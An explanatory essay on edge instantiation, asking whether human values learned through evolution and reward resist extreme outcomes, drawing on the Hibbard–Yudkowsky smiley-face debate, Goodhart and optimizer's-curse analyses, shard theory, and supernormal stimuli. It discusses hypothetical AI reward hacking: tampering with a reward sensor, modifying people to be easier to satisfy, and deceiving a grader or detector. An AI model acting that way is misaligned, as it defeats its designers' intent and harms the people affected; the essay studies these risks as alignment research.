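# What human minds show about whether learned values resist extreme outcomes

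## What is edge instantiation, and why ask about human minds?

Edge instantiation is a proposed failure mode of artificial intelligence in which the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal is a strange extreme that the goal's author never intended. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online reference work, the best-scoring option on many problems lies at the edge of the space of possible solutions, far from the typical examples the author had in mind. A more capable system searches more of that space, so a goal that produces sensible behavior in a weak system can produce bizarre behavior in a strong one.

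Some arguments for catastrophic risk from AI depend on this tendency. Humans are relevant to those arguments because they are the only known generally intelligent minds, and because their values came from evolution and learning by reward. If human values lead to strange extremes once people have the means, the values of trained AI systems may well do the same. If human values do not, the extremes may depend on a way of choosing that evolution and learning do not necessarily produce.

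### The smiling faces

The standard example began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws could not keep a very intelligent machine safe, because laws are ambiguous and the machine might look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what those machines had learned as the source of reward in more powerful machines, so that human happiness would strengthen a machine's behavior and unhappiness would weaken it. Later retellings often describe only a machine that makes people smile. Hibbard's proposal was broader, and it warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because doing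 so might reward behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute, thought the proposal would be fatal. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes an early form of his objection, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the machine's test for happiness. The more familiar version, a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley faces, comes from a later book chapter by Yudkowsky. The goal doesn't specify how big a face should be. If reward grows with the number of smiling faces and matter is limited, the best plan therefore pushes size to an extreme, making each face as small as the recognizer will accept.

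Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny picture from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that a young machine cannot make molecular faces, so its trainers have no chance to mark them as wrong. Once the machine can make them, the vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the trainers' frowns.

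Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, separated telling two objects apart from deciding which of them belongs in the category "smile", two abilities that Hibbard's reply had conflated. The first is easy, but the second is harder because the training examples do not determine the answer. Suppose three smiles are marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car are marked as negative. A concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits those examples exactly as well as one that excludes them, so which concept the system learns depends on how it generalizes. The argument shows that a learner could arrive at the bad concept, but how often real learners would do so is an open empirical question.

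Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not help, because a powerful machine could fix real human faces in a permanent smile. Hibbard eventually conceded a version of this point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), writing that the machine would maximize its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley-face argument moot as a result. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he classed the error as a form of wireheading, which means seeking the reward signal itself instead of the things that normally produce it.

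### What the objective leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the problem in general form in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of those variables. This usually happens because the variables compete for the same money, matter or attention, so the system takes resources from what the objective ignores and uses them for what it rewards.

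*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works this out for a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total utility is A + B + C + D. No attribute can fall below zero, and limited attention and screen space impose the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The highest possible total is 20, reached when every attribute is 5. If the objective includes only A and B, the system does best by raising each of them to about 7.07 and cutting C and D to zero, even though the objective does not penalize C or D. Total utility then falls to about 14.1.

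When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, total utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell, so early results would have looked like success. They proved that whenever this kind of optimization settles at a point, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit.

The proof covers objectives that completely ignore some attributes. Sven Neth has objected that a stand-in measure can also respond to everything people care about, only more crudely. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar stand-ins such as test scores for education and step counts for health. The objection matters for humans because a person's values may touch on nearly everything important to them, which would leave few variables free to drift.

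Two online essays question Russell's claim on other grounds. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only when a system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* concedes that the claim is less obvious when variables need only reach plausible values, but, as its title indicates, a drive to remove uncertainty can also be dangerous.

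### Picking the highest score

Behind all of these examples stands one way of choosing, which mathematicians write as *argmax*: from all available options, take the one that scores highest on some measure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define their agent in this way. For each possible policy π, the agent adds up the rewards r(o) of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities ρ(o | π), and it then executes

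π* = arg max over π of Σ ρ(o | π) r(o).

They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this type causes catastrophe with almost any fixed goal that concerns only outcomes, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network just falls over. The harm comes from the agent's competence, and limiting its capability by the right amount produces good results.

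*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how large an error in the goal must be to cause a bad outcome in a world with finitely many states, each of which people value between 0 and 1. If people rate no state as perfect, an error about a single state is enough. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 will choose the crash.

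If people rate *m* states as perfect (and use at least three different ratings overall), a catastrophic error has to cover at least *m* + 1 states, because the agent must undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue a terrible one. Human wants should therefore leave more room for error when many different outcomes would fully satisfy them. These are worst-case results, however. Cross and colleagues show that a disastrous copy of human values can pass a strict accuracy test, but they don't model how likely training is to produce one.

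Humans may not choose by argmax at all. Shard theory, for example, describes human values as many learned influences that activate in particular situations, with no stored total to maximize.

### Evolution and learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high reward. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* gives the example of a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games with the score as its reward. The essay warns that a more capable system outside a video game might find that it could get more reward by tampering with its own reward sensor.

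Many versions of the method learn from the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose a learner expects 2 units. If it receives 5, the error is +3 and the behavior that came before grows stronger. If it receives nothing, the error is −2 and the behavior weakens. If it receives exactly 2, the error is zero and the behavior doesn't change. The same is true of any reward the learner fully expects, however large.

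Brains appear to do something similar. Hibbard's 2014 book cites studies, including Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), that found detailed correlations between neural activity in learning animals and algorithms that computer scientists had designed. Hibbard infers that the neurons learn by the same algorithms, but a correlation can't establish that.

Evolution produced the circuitry that determines what counts as a reward. Natural selection favored whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. This produced nervous systems that respond to food, warmth, sex, company and relief from pain, because those things went together with fitness in the environments where human ancestors lived. Selection did not make fitness itself a goal in anyone's mind.

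Learning within a lifetime then built the particular values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes one step of this learning. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile activates the person's reward center. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, and the person is more inclined to seek the friend's company the next time the friend is nearby. Hibbard had given a similar account in the 2003 exchange, saying that babies love their mothers because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and that as babies learn, these simple values connect to a rich set of values about the mother as a person.

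A mismatch can arise at either stage. *Why Agent Foundations?* gives the example of people who use condoms although selection shaped their species for reproductive success, which is a mismatch between genetic fitness and what people want. A person who prefers a drug to the company of friends illustrates a different mismatch, between the reward signal and the activities that used to produce it. Contraception is strong evidence that evolved minds do not pursue what evolution selected for, but weak evidence about whether people carry their own values to extremes.

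### Two readings of the human case

On an alarming reading, human drives already run to extremes wherever technology allows. The taste for sweetness developed when the sweetest things available were fruit and honey, and factories now make products with far more sugar. Arbital describes the same pattern in machines, where a goal that looked harmless among familiar options produces strange results when new options appear. The pattern isn't limited to bodily pleasures. *Value capture* (Nguyen 2024) describes people whose rich and subtle values give way to step counts, Twitter likes, citation rates or grade averages. On this reading, if most people still live moderately, it is because they lack better technology or the power to use it.

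The reassuring reading is that moderation comes from people's values themselves, since many people could pursue some extreme and do not. Hibbard gave Yudkowsky a personal example in 2003. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple, basic reward for him, yet he had no inclination to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. The sound had become connected to a person and a shared life, and a recording would supply only the sound. Similarly, many people have enough money to spend their days on a single pleasure, but most of them keep up families, friendships and work.

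One man's report about his marriage is slight evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with his concession nine years later that a reward-maximizing machine would modify people. The two positions are consistent only if Hibbard himself was not maximizing reward. The two readings disagree about whether a person's choices follow learned values or reward. Someone guided by learned values may not want a counterfeit that delivers more reward, while someone whose choices track reward should take it as soon as it is good enough and easy enough to get.

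### Three meanings of "extreme"

The two sides often cite different kinds of extremes, and evidence about one kind may say little about another.

An extreme can be an *unusual stimulus*, such as a drink sweeter than any fruit. If the alarming reading is right, people will choose the stronger version whenever they can get it, and will choose it more as manufacturers improve it. If the reassuring reading is right, people will enjoy many such products as part of a varied life but refuse those they recognize as fake versions of something they care about. Some attraction is compatible with both readings, so sales figures for sweets do little to show which is right. It is more informative to measure how many people give up other things they value for the stimulus.

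It can also be *a single value that overrides all the others*, as in severe addiction or fanaticism. The stimulus may be ordinary, as when a person sacrifices health, family and friends for a career. If the alarming reading is correct, addicts and fanatics are early cases of a general tendency, and single-minded lives should become more common as people gain the means to live them. If the reassuring reading is correct, such lives should remain a minority even among the rich, and most should result from particular causes such as illness, isolation or group pressure.

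The smiley-face story concerns the larger possibility of *a world remade to fit one value*. An addict may have no wish to change anyone else's life, while a ruler with varied private tastes may force one ideal on millions. On the alarming reading, people with great power should reshape as much of their surroundings as they can, and more as their power grows. On the reassuring reading, they should divide their resources among several aims and stop at some point even when they could continue. History can test this only partly, because every ruler has faced rivals, scarce resources and a short life, and nobody has ever had the power to rebuild a galaxy. Either reading would lead us to expect that no one has remade the world so far, so the useful evidence is how people's aims change as the limits on them loosen.

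## How might values built from learned heuristics avoid extremes?

The reassuring reading is right only if a mind can hold values and pursue them competently without searching for whatever scores highest on them. Shard theory is one account of how a mind could do this. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI alignment researchers, developed it in a series of essays in 2022, and Turner worked out its implications for extreme outcomes.

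### The candy shard

Turner calls each of the learned influences that make up a person's values a shard. Someone who values candy has a candy shard, which consists of perhaps a few thousand small rules that tens of thousands of rewarding experiences have built up over a lifetime. Turner gives three examples, with invented numbers:

- If candy appears in the center of the visual field, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, the sugar level is below 6 and the current plan makes candy obtainable, make getting candy a subgoal.
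- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

A person who lost the salivation rule would still value candy, and so would a person whose rule applied at a hunger level of 14. But if the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry. The shard can therefore still work with many small defects, but not if its rules are about the wrong object.

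A person's policy is a function π: C → A from mental contexts to actions, and the candy shard is one part of that function. Argmax instead needs a function that gives every possible plan a number. Turner therefore calls "maximize my candy value" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. The learned rules may not rank plans at all. Someone could still search for the input that makes the brain's candy circuits fire hardest, but Turner expects them to find a strange input that sets off the circuits without providing much candy.

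Turner concedes that people who talk about maximizing their values usually mean something looser, such as doing as well as possible by the things they care about. People also compare plans, which Pope's version of the theory allows for. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Pope described two ways in which people have values: they tend to think of certain kinds of plan, and they prefer some of those plans to others. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters rescuing her. An explosion that threw her body into the street would also get her out, but that plan doesn't come to mind.

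If Pope is right, people do rank options, but they rank a short list that already leaves out most of the monstrous ones. Turner's argument can still hold even if the brain contains something that could be maximized, because it requires only that people do not normally search all possible plans for the one they would rate highest.

### Working hard and being graded as hard-working

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy "value-child" and the second "evaluation-child".

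At first evaluation-child and value-child behave alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and the model's flaws begin to affect his choices. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model gives slightly higher grades to plans that involve being near the gym teacher, and evaluation-child spends less time on his work. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees to the left makes the model return a grade of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He would do it, because high grades are all he wants. Value-child has no reason to look for such a trick, and he drops a plan when he foresees that it won't involve hard work.

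Turner calls evaluation-child's way of choosing "grader optimization", meaning that the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent tries to increase. An agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer, as when a person thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. That person would be a grader-optimizer if their only aim in life were to find the plan that they would rate as most fun.

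Value-child could still fool himself by accident. Turner answers that thinking is itself something people decide to do. Suppose an argument would persuade anyone who studied it to abandon their work and give that choice an enormous rating. Value-child must first decide whether to study the argument, and at that stage he still cares about his work. If he can predict the effect, he will rate studying it as a bad idea and leave it alone. His values guide his search for plans, so they also steer it away from plans that would corrupt his judgment.

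This protection depends on how well the agent knows its own weaknesses. People often do know theirs, as when someone who gambles too much stays out of casinos, but nobody can avoid a trap they can't predict. Turner accepts that some errors will get through. For example, a researcher choosing among three projects may pass over the best one because of a bad mood. Turner claims that such mistakes stay fairly small when a person considers few options and isn't trying to find the errors.

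### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Probability theory shows why the number of options matters. When people choose the option with the highest estimate, they tend to choose one whose estimate is too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero, and estimates with standard normal errors. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Their 2007 correction replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed that this shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

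Now suppose the options differ in value. Each has a true value V and an independent error E, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the chooser sees only the score V + E. Because V and E have the same distribution, each makes up half of any score on average. If mₙ is the average maximum of *n* standard normal draws, the winning score averages √2 × mₙ, and the winner's true value and error each average mₙ/√2. For ten options, mₙ is about 1.54, so the winner's true value and error each average about 1.09.

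In the last two columns of the table, the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution, so very large errors are much more common. Far out in the tail of the t distribution, doubling the size of an error makes it only about eight times rarer. With a normal distribution, an error above 4 is already about 700 times rarer than an error above 2.

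| Options compared | Winner's true value (normal errors) | Winner's error (normal errors) | Winner's true value (heavy-tailed errors) | Winner's error (heavy-tailed errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.35 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.03 | 140 |

When errors are normally distributed, a wider search still leads to better choices, even though the chosen option is worth, on average, only half its score. The top-scoring option out of a million is worth 3.44 on average, which is less than the 4.86 of the best option available but far more than the top-scoring option out of ten.

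With heavy-tailed errors, widening the search eventually removes nearly all of its benefit. The winner of a million options is worth 0.03, compared with zero for an option picked at random. The heavy-tailed errors in this example are also larger overall, which partly explains the gap at ten options, but larger normal errors would never make the winner's value fall as the search widened.

This is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which a measure tracks something well enough over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. In the heavy-tailed example, score and value have a correlation of 0.5 across all options, but the very highest scores contain almost no information about value.

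In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa concluded that when errors are independent of the true value, optimizing as hard as possible is safe if the errors are light-tailed, but not if they are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to language models that learn from human ratings. Developers often penalize such a model for drifting too far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty does not solve the problem when the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed.

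Independence is a generous assumption for human judgment. A fraudulent investment, for example, has a large error because someone designed it to look good.

Smith and Winkler propose discounting high estimates using prior knowledge about values and errors. With normal errors, this halves every score, which corrects the chooser's expectations but doesn't change which option ranks first. With heavy-tailed errors, it changes the choice. An option that scores about 3 has an expected true value of roughly 1, while one that scores 100 has an expected true value of only about 0.04, so a well-informed chooser would reject the higher-scoring option. People do something similar when they distrust an offer that looks too good to be true. However, the chooser has to know how the errors behave, and Arbital warns that a wide enough search will also find any flaws in that knowledge.

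Turner argues, in effect, that people stay in the top row of the table. They consider few options and avoid lines of thought they expect to mislead them. Critics have challenged both points.

### Replies from Shah and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a capable agent's plans are strongly selected no matter how the agent thinks. This holds even if the agent considers only two or three plans, because two or three random plans would almost never be any good. Some process must have selected them, and if it selected for slightly the wrong thing, the results could still be terrible. Shah imagined an "almost-value-child" who learned to value challenging work and therefore enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

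Turner answered that imperfect values do much less damage than an imperfect grader. If an agent searches every possible plan for the highest grade, one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the outcome. If a shard lacks a rule, behavior changes only in the situations where the rule would have applied. People love their mothers for years even though the values behind that love aren't exactly correct. Shah replied that the concern was shards that pursue the wrong goal, rather than shards with missing rules. Trainers who want an AI to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and the resulting shard would competently steer it toward pictures.

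They also disagreed about whether Turner's distinction was clear. Turner had sketched a program that starts with an empty plan, considers five changes at a time and accepts a change if it predicts more diamonds. Shah thought this looked like ordinary optimization of a diamond score. Turner replied that an agent's history affects which plans it thinks of. An agent rewarded for making diamonds learns to generate plans about diamonds, so it would rarely come up with a plan to study and deceive its own diamond-detector. Turner acknowledged having no satisfactory general definition of grader optimization. Turner also expected that some changes in the strength of shards would cause abrupt and dangerous changes in behavior.

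Shah's objection is most serious for engineers, who need an AI's values to match their own. No engineer designed human values, and a person who values unusual things isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the objection also leaves a gap in the reassuring reading, because Turner explains only why people would avoid being fooled about what they value. They might still pursue a genuine value without limit and remake much of the world to suit it. If they don't, there must be another reason, perhaps that their values compete or that they can fully satisfy some of their wants.

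Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, questioned whether robustness depends on having no grader. A grader could contain a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and score a plan by a weighted average of the patterns it resembles. Deleting a few patterns would not change the scores much, just as a person can lose the salivation rule and still value candy. Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never update and that face an enormous space of plans. Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and revised the definition to cover only agents whose main aim is a high grade.

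Byrnes's example shows that a grader can be robust to random damage, but making it robust to a determined search is harder. Averaging over many patterns cancels independent errors. It doesn't remove a mistake that all the patterns share, and a wide search can find that mistake.

Another critic pointed out that people can turn a value into an explicit goal. Suppose a pandemic moves value-child's classes online and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. Most of the cues that used to trigger his work habits are gone. But he can tell himself that he wants to work hard, then look for likely distractions and plan around them, without waiting for new habits to form. This ability makes people effective in unfamiliar places. It also gives them a goal they could try to maximize, so context-bound habits cannot fully explain why most people live moderately.

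### Does the genome specify human values?

Shard theory holds that people learn most of their values during their lives. Turner defended this premise in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). A person learns the concept of death, and nobody could predict before birth which neurons would encode it. Genes therefore can't wire a circuit to detect thoughts about death and respond with fear. Turner applied the same reasoning to thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner or recognizing a sunk cost. But the wiring of the senses is predictable, so genes could, for instance, connect a detector for cute faces to the retina and have it trigger a reward.

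Evolution could have built circuits that detect learned concepts if those concepts reliably end up in the same places in everyone's brain. Turner's counterexample is people blind from birth, who care about others even though their brains develop a very different layout. A circuit that checked the usual place for thoughts about people would not find them there. Turner initially put the chance that evolution had built such circuits below 4 percent, raised it to about 8 percent after a conversation with another researcher, and then lowered it to 3 percent. The last change was partly due to old research that traced chicks' seemingly innate pecking to movements they had practiced inside the egg.

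One participant in the debate estimated that the synapses of an adult's cortex and cerebellum can hold about 10¹⁵ bits of information, while the whole genome holds about 10⁹. Genes therefore can't specify most of the brain's detailed wiring, but a few thousand bits in the right place might be enough to establish an important value.

Several readers of Turner's essay suggested how genes could do this without specifying where a concept will form. A simple inborn circuit could respond to rough signs of the right thing at a critical age, and the brain could then attach that response to whatever learned concept was active at the time. Imprinting, in which a young animal becomes attached to a parent it sees early in life, seems to work roughly this way. Genes could also use signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which regulated behavior long before complex brains existed. These proposals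 weaken the claim that genes have no access to concepts, although most still require a good deal of learning.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, challenged the premise with evidence from behavior genetics in *The heritability of human values* (2022). Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences between people. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and moral and religious values are also heritable. The heritability of intelligence, he added, rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood, whereas a theory in which learning takes over after birth would seem to predict a fall. He also rejected Turner's argument about location,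 arguing that genes build hands and hearts without first scanning an adult body and that it is unclear why they could not build a fear of death.

Turner replied that a trait can be heritable without being specified in advance. Mathematical ability is heritable, but human ancestors faced little selection for mathematics, so genes probably do not encode circuits for it. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn. Another participant gave the example of basketball, which probably runs in families largely because height does. Such indirect effects could also grow with age, as people gain more freedom to choose surroundings that suit them.

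A trait can also have low heritability even when genes direct its development. People grow two feet because of their genes, but foot number has a heritability close to zero, because nearly everyone who lacks a foot lost it through accident or illness. A heritability of 0.4 for political values therefore can't show whether those values are learned or inborn. Most twin studies also compare people within a single culture, so they reveal little about how far culture shapes the values its members share.

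Heritability estimates from twin studies are disputed. In a reply included in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, points out that twin models count interactions between genes and the family environment as purely genetic effects.

Miller's evidence rules out a strict blank slate, on which genes would have no influence on differences in values. Shard theory never required one, since it has always assumed inborn rewards, which can vary from person to person. By the end of the exchange, Turner and Miller agreed on most points. Turner accepted that evolution selected for minds that tend to care more about their own group, but still denied that genes specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. Turner also said that the account of how shards work didn't depend on the premise about learning.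 Values that influence decisions only in certain contexts could resist extremes whether they came from genes or from experience.

However, if genes can connect rewards to the senses but not to learned concepts, then inborn rewards must respond to simple cues, such as a sweet taste or a rounded face, which are relatively easy to fake. A person choosing among five snacks considers very few options, but the manufacturers may have tested thousands of recipes to find those five.

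## Do artificial stimuli exploit human drives?

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved. Biologists discovered the effect in animals, including gulls, and several writers have used it to explain overeating, pornography and compulsive screen use. If they are right, snack manufacturers may be making foods that trigger people's appetites more strongly than natural foods do.

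### Gulls, eggs and beer bottles

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Around 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. The object that drew the most pecks hardly resembled a head. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes it as a slender red rod that tapered to a point, with three white bands near the end.

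When ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated Tinbergen's experiment in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), they pointed out that his original data did not show the preference for a red spot that later writers claimed they showed. That problem concerns the color of the spot, and Ross-Smith used the striped rod successfully with a related species almost sixty years after Tinbergen's work.

It is still unclear why chicks prefer the rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a crouching chick first sees the bill from below, which makes the red spot look longer, but Ross-Smith found little support for this. Some evidence suggested that the rod shares features with the food chicks prefer, but the preference could also be an accidental by-product of their nervous systems. Ross-Smith also found that chicks learn quickly. The youngest pecked readily at flat pictures of heads, while heavier and presumably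 older chicks pecked less at the pictures and more at real heads.

Some birds respond similarly to exaggerated eggs. Oystercatchers will roll huge fake eggs into their nests, and plovers respond more to white eggs with black spots than to their own drab brown ones, according to Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017).

The best-known case outside the laboratory is from Western Australia, where male jewel beetles tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, as Gwynne and Rentz described in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983). Like the females, the bottles were large, golden brown and covered in small bumps. The two biologists set out four bottles on open ground, and two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists moved them. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013)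 adds that one male held on while ants bit his genitals.

The beetles are a strong case for the alarming reading because the fake displaced all their other behavior, including mating with real females. But exaggerating a cue does not always work. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, expecting the parents to bring more food. They found no increase, and the males brought less. *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition* reports that Oriental reed warblers were less likely to throw out large model eggs than medium ones, but abandoned nests with large eggs more often.

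### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer something more extreme than anything they have been rewarded for. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometers but not for pecking at a slightly yellower light of 570. When he tested them with other colors, they pecked most at about 540 nanometers. Their preference had moved past the rewarded light, away from the unrewarded one, an effect psychologists call peak shift.

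Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward builds a tendency to peck that is strongest at the rewarded color and spreads to similar ones. Lack of reward builds a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way from the unrewarded color. The animal's behavior depends on the difference between the two. A textbook by the psychologist John Staddon gives a formula of this type, using bell-shaped curves. With equal curves and a width chosen for illustration, the response to a wavelength *u* is

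exp[−(u − 550)²/900] − exp[−(u − 570)²/900].

| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510 | 0.169 | 0.018 | 0.151 |
| 520 | 0.368 | 0.062 | 0.306 |
| 530 | 0.641 | 0.169 | 0.472 |
| 540 | 0.895 | 0.368 | 0.527 |
| 550 | 1.000 | 0.641 | 0.359 |
| 560 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.000 |
| 570 | 0.641 | 1.000 | −0.359 |

The tendency to peck is strongest at 550, but the tendency to hold back spreads to that color strongly enough that the pigeons peck most at 540. Subtracting one tendency from the other doesn't explain why Hanson's pigeons also pecked more overall than pigeons trained only on the rewarded light. Staddon attributes this to competition between pecking and the birds' other activities.

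The table also shows that the response fades as the color becomes less familiar, with both curves approaching zero below 540 nanometers. Real pigeons' responding also dropped sharply at 530 nanometers and below when the unrewarded light was at 560, according to Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, call the preference "directional, but limited".

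Not every preference has this limit. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. When a stimulus changes in a way that doesn't affect its intensity, such as in color, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus, but when it becomes more intense, responses often keep rising. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and the response to supernormal stimuli, so learned and inborn preferences seem open to the same kind of exaggeration.

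Language may extend a human preference further than simple learning would. Livesey and McLaren taught people to tell apart two very similar greens, then tested them on a wider range of colors. At first people were most accurate on colors just beyond the training pair, much as pigeons are. Later in testing, they were most accurate at the far ends of the range. The early peak appeared in people who couldn't put the difference into words. Someone with a rule such as "the bluer one goes on the left" can apply it to colors unlike any in training. The experiment measured classification, not desire, but it suggests that an explicit goal can lead people further from familiar cases than habit does.

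### Why selection leaves one side open

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, offered a reason why natural selection doesn't remove a preference for giant eggs. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* (Bose, Windorfer and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the idea: such preferences can arise when, under the conditions animals face, the benefit of choosing something slightly exaggerated outweighs the harm of choosing something too exaggerated.

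Suppose a bird's eggs are between 60 and 80 millimeters long and the smallest ones seldom hatch. Birds that neglect small eggs in favor of larger ones will leave more offspring. The rules "prefer eggs near 75 millimeters" and "prefer the larger egg" produce nearly the same behavior, because no bird encounters a 150-millimeter egg. Selection works against a preference for small eggs, but not against a preference for eggs larger than any that occur. In Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, the training examples likewise fit both the intended concept and a much broader one.

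Bose and colleagues tested a small African fish that lives in empty snail shells. They offered the fish 3D-printed replicas up to three standard deviations larger than the average natural shell. The average preferred size was 2.6 standard deviations above the natural average. Larger shells probably protect the fish better, so the preference isn't necessarily a mistake, and the study didn't include shells too large to be useful.

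The argument fits the human taste for sweetness well, since early humans never came across soft drinks. But human appetite has upper limits. Most people find a drink unpleasant above a certain concentration of sugar, and food developers look for the "bliss point", the concentration that people like best.

### Ultra-processed food

In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued that modern products exploit human instincts much as a painted egg exploits a bird's. *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, is the most direct test of this for food. The researchers housed 20 adults in a hospital ward for four weeks. They served ultra-processed meals (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) for two weeks and minimally processed meals for the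 other two, in random order. They matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked.

People ate about 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on it in two weeks and lost the same amount on the other diet. However, they rated the two sets of meals about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed food faster, and its solid parts had more calories per gram. The result only partly fits Barrett's account, because people overate without finding the food more attractive. Something about the food overrode the signals that normally stop people eating.

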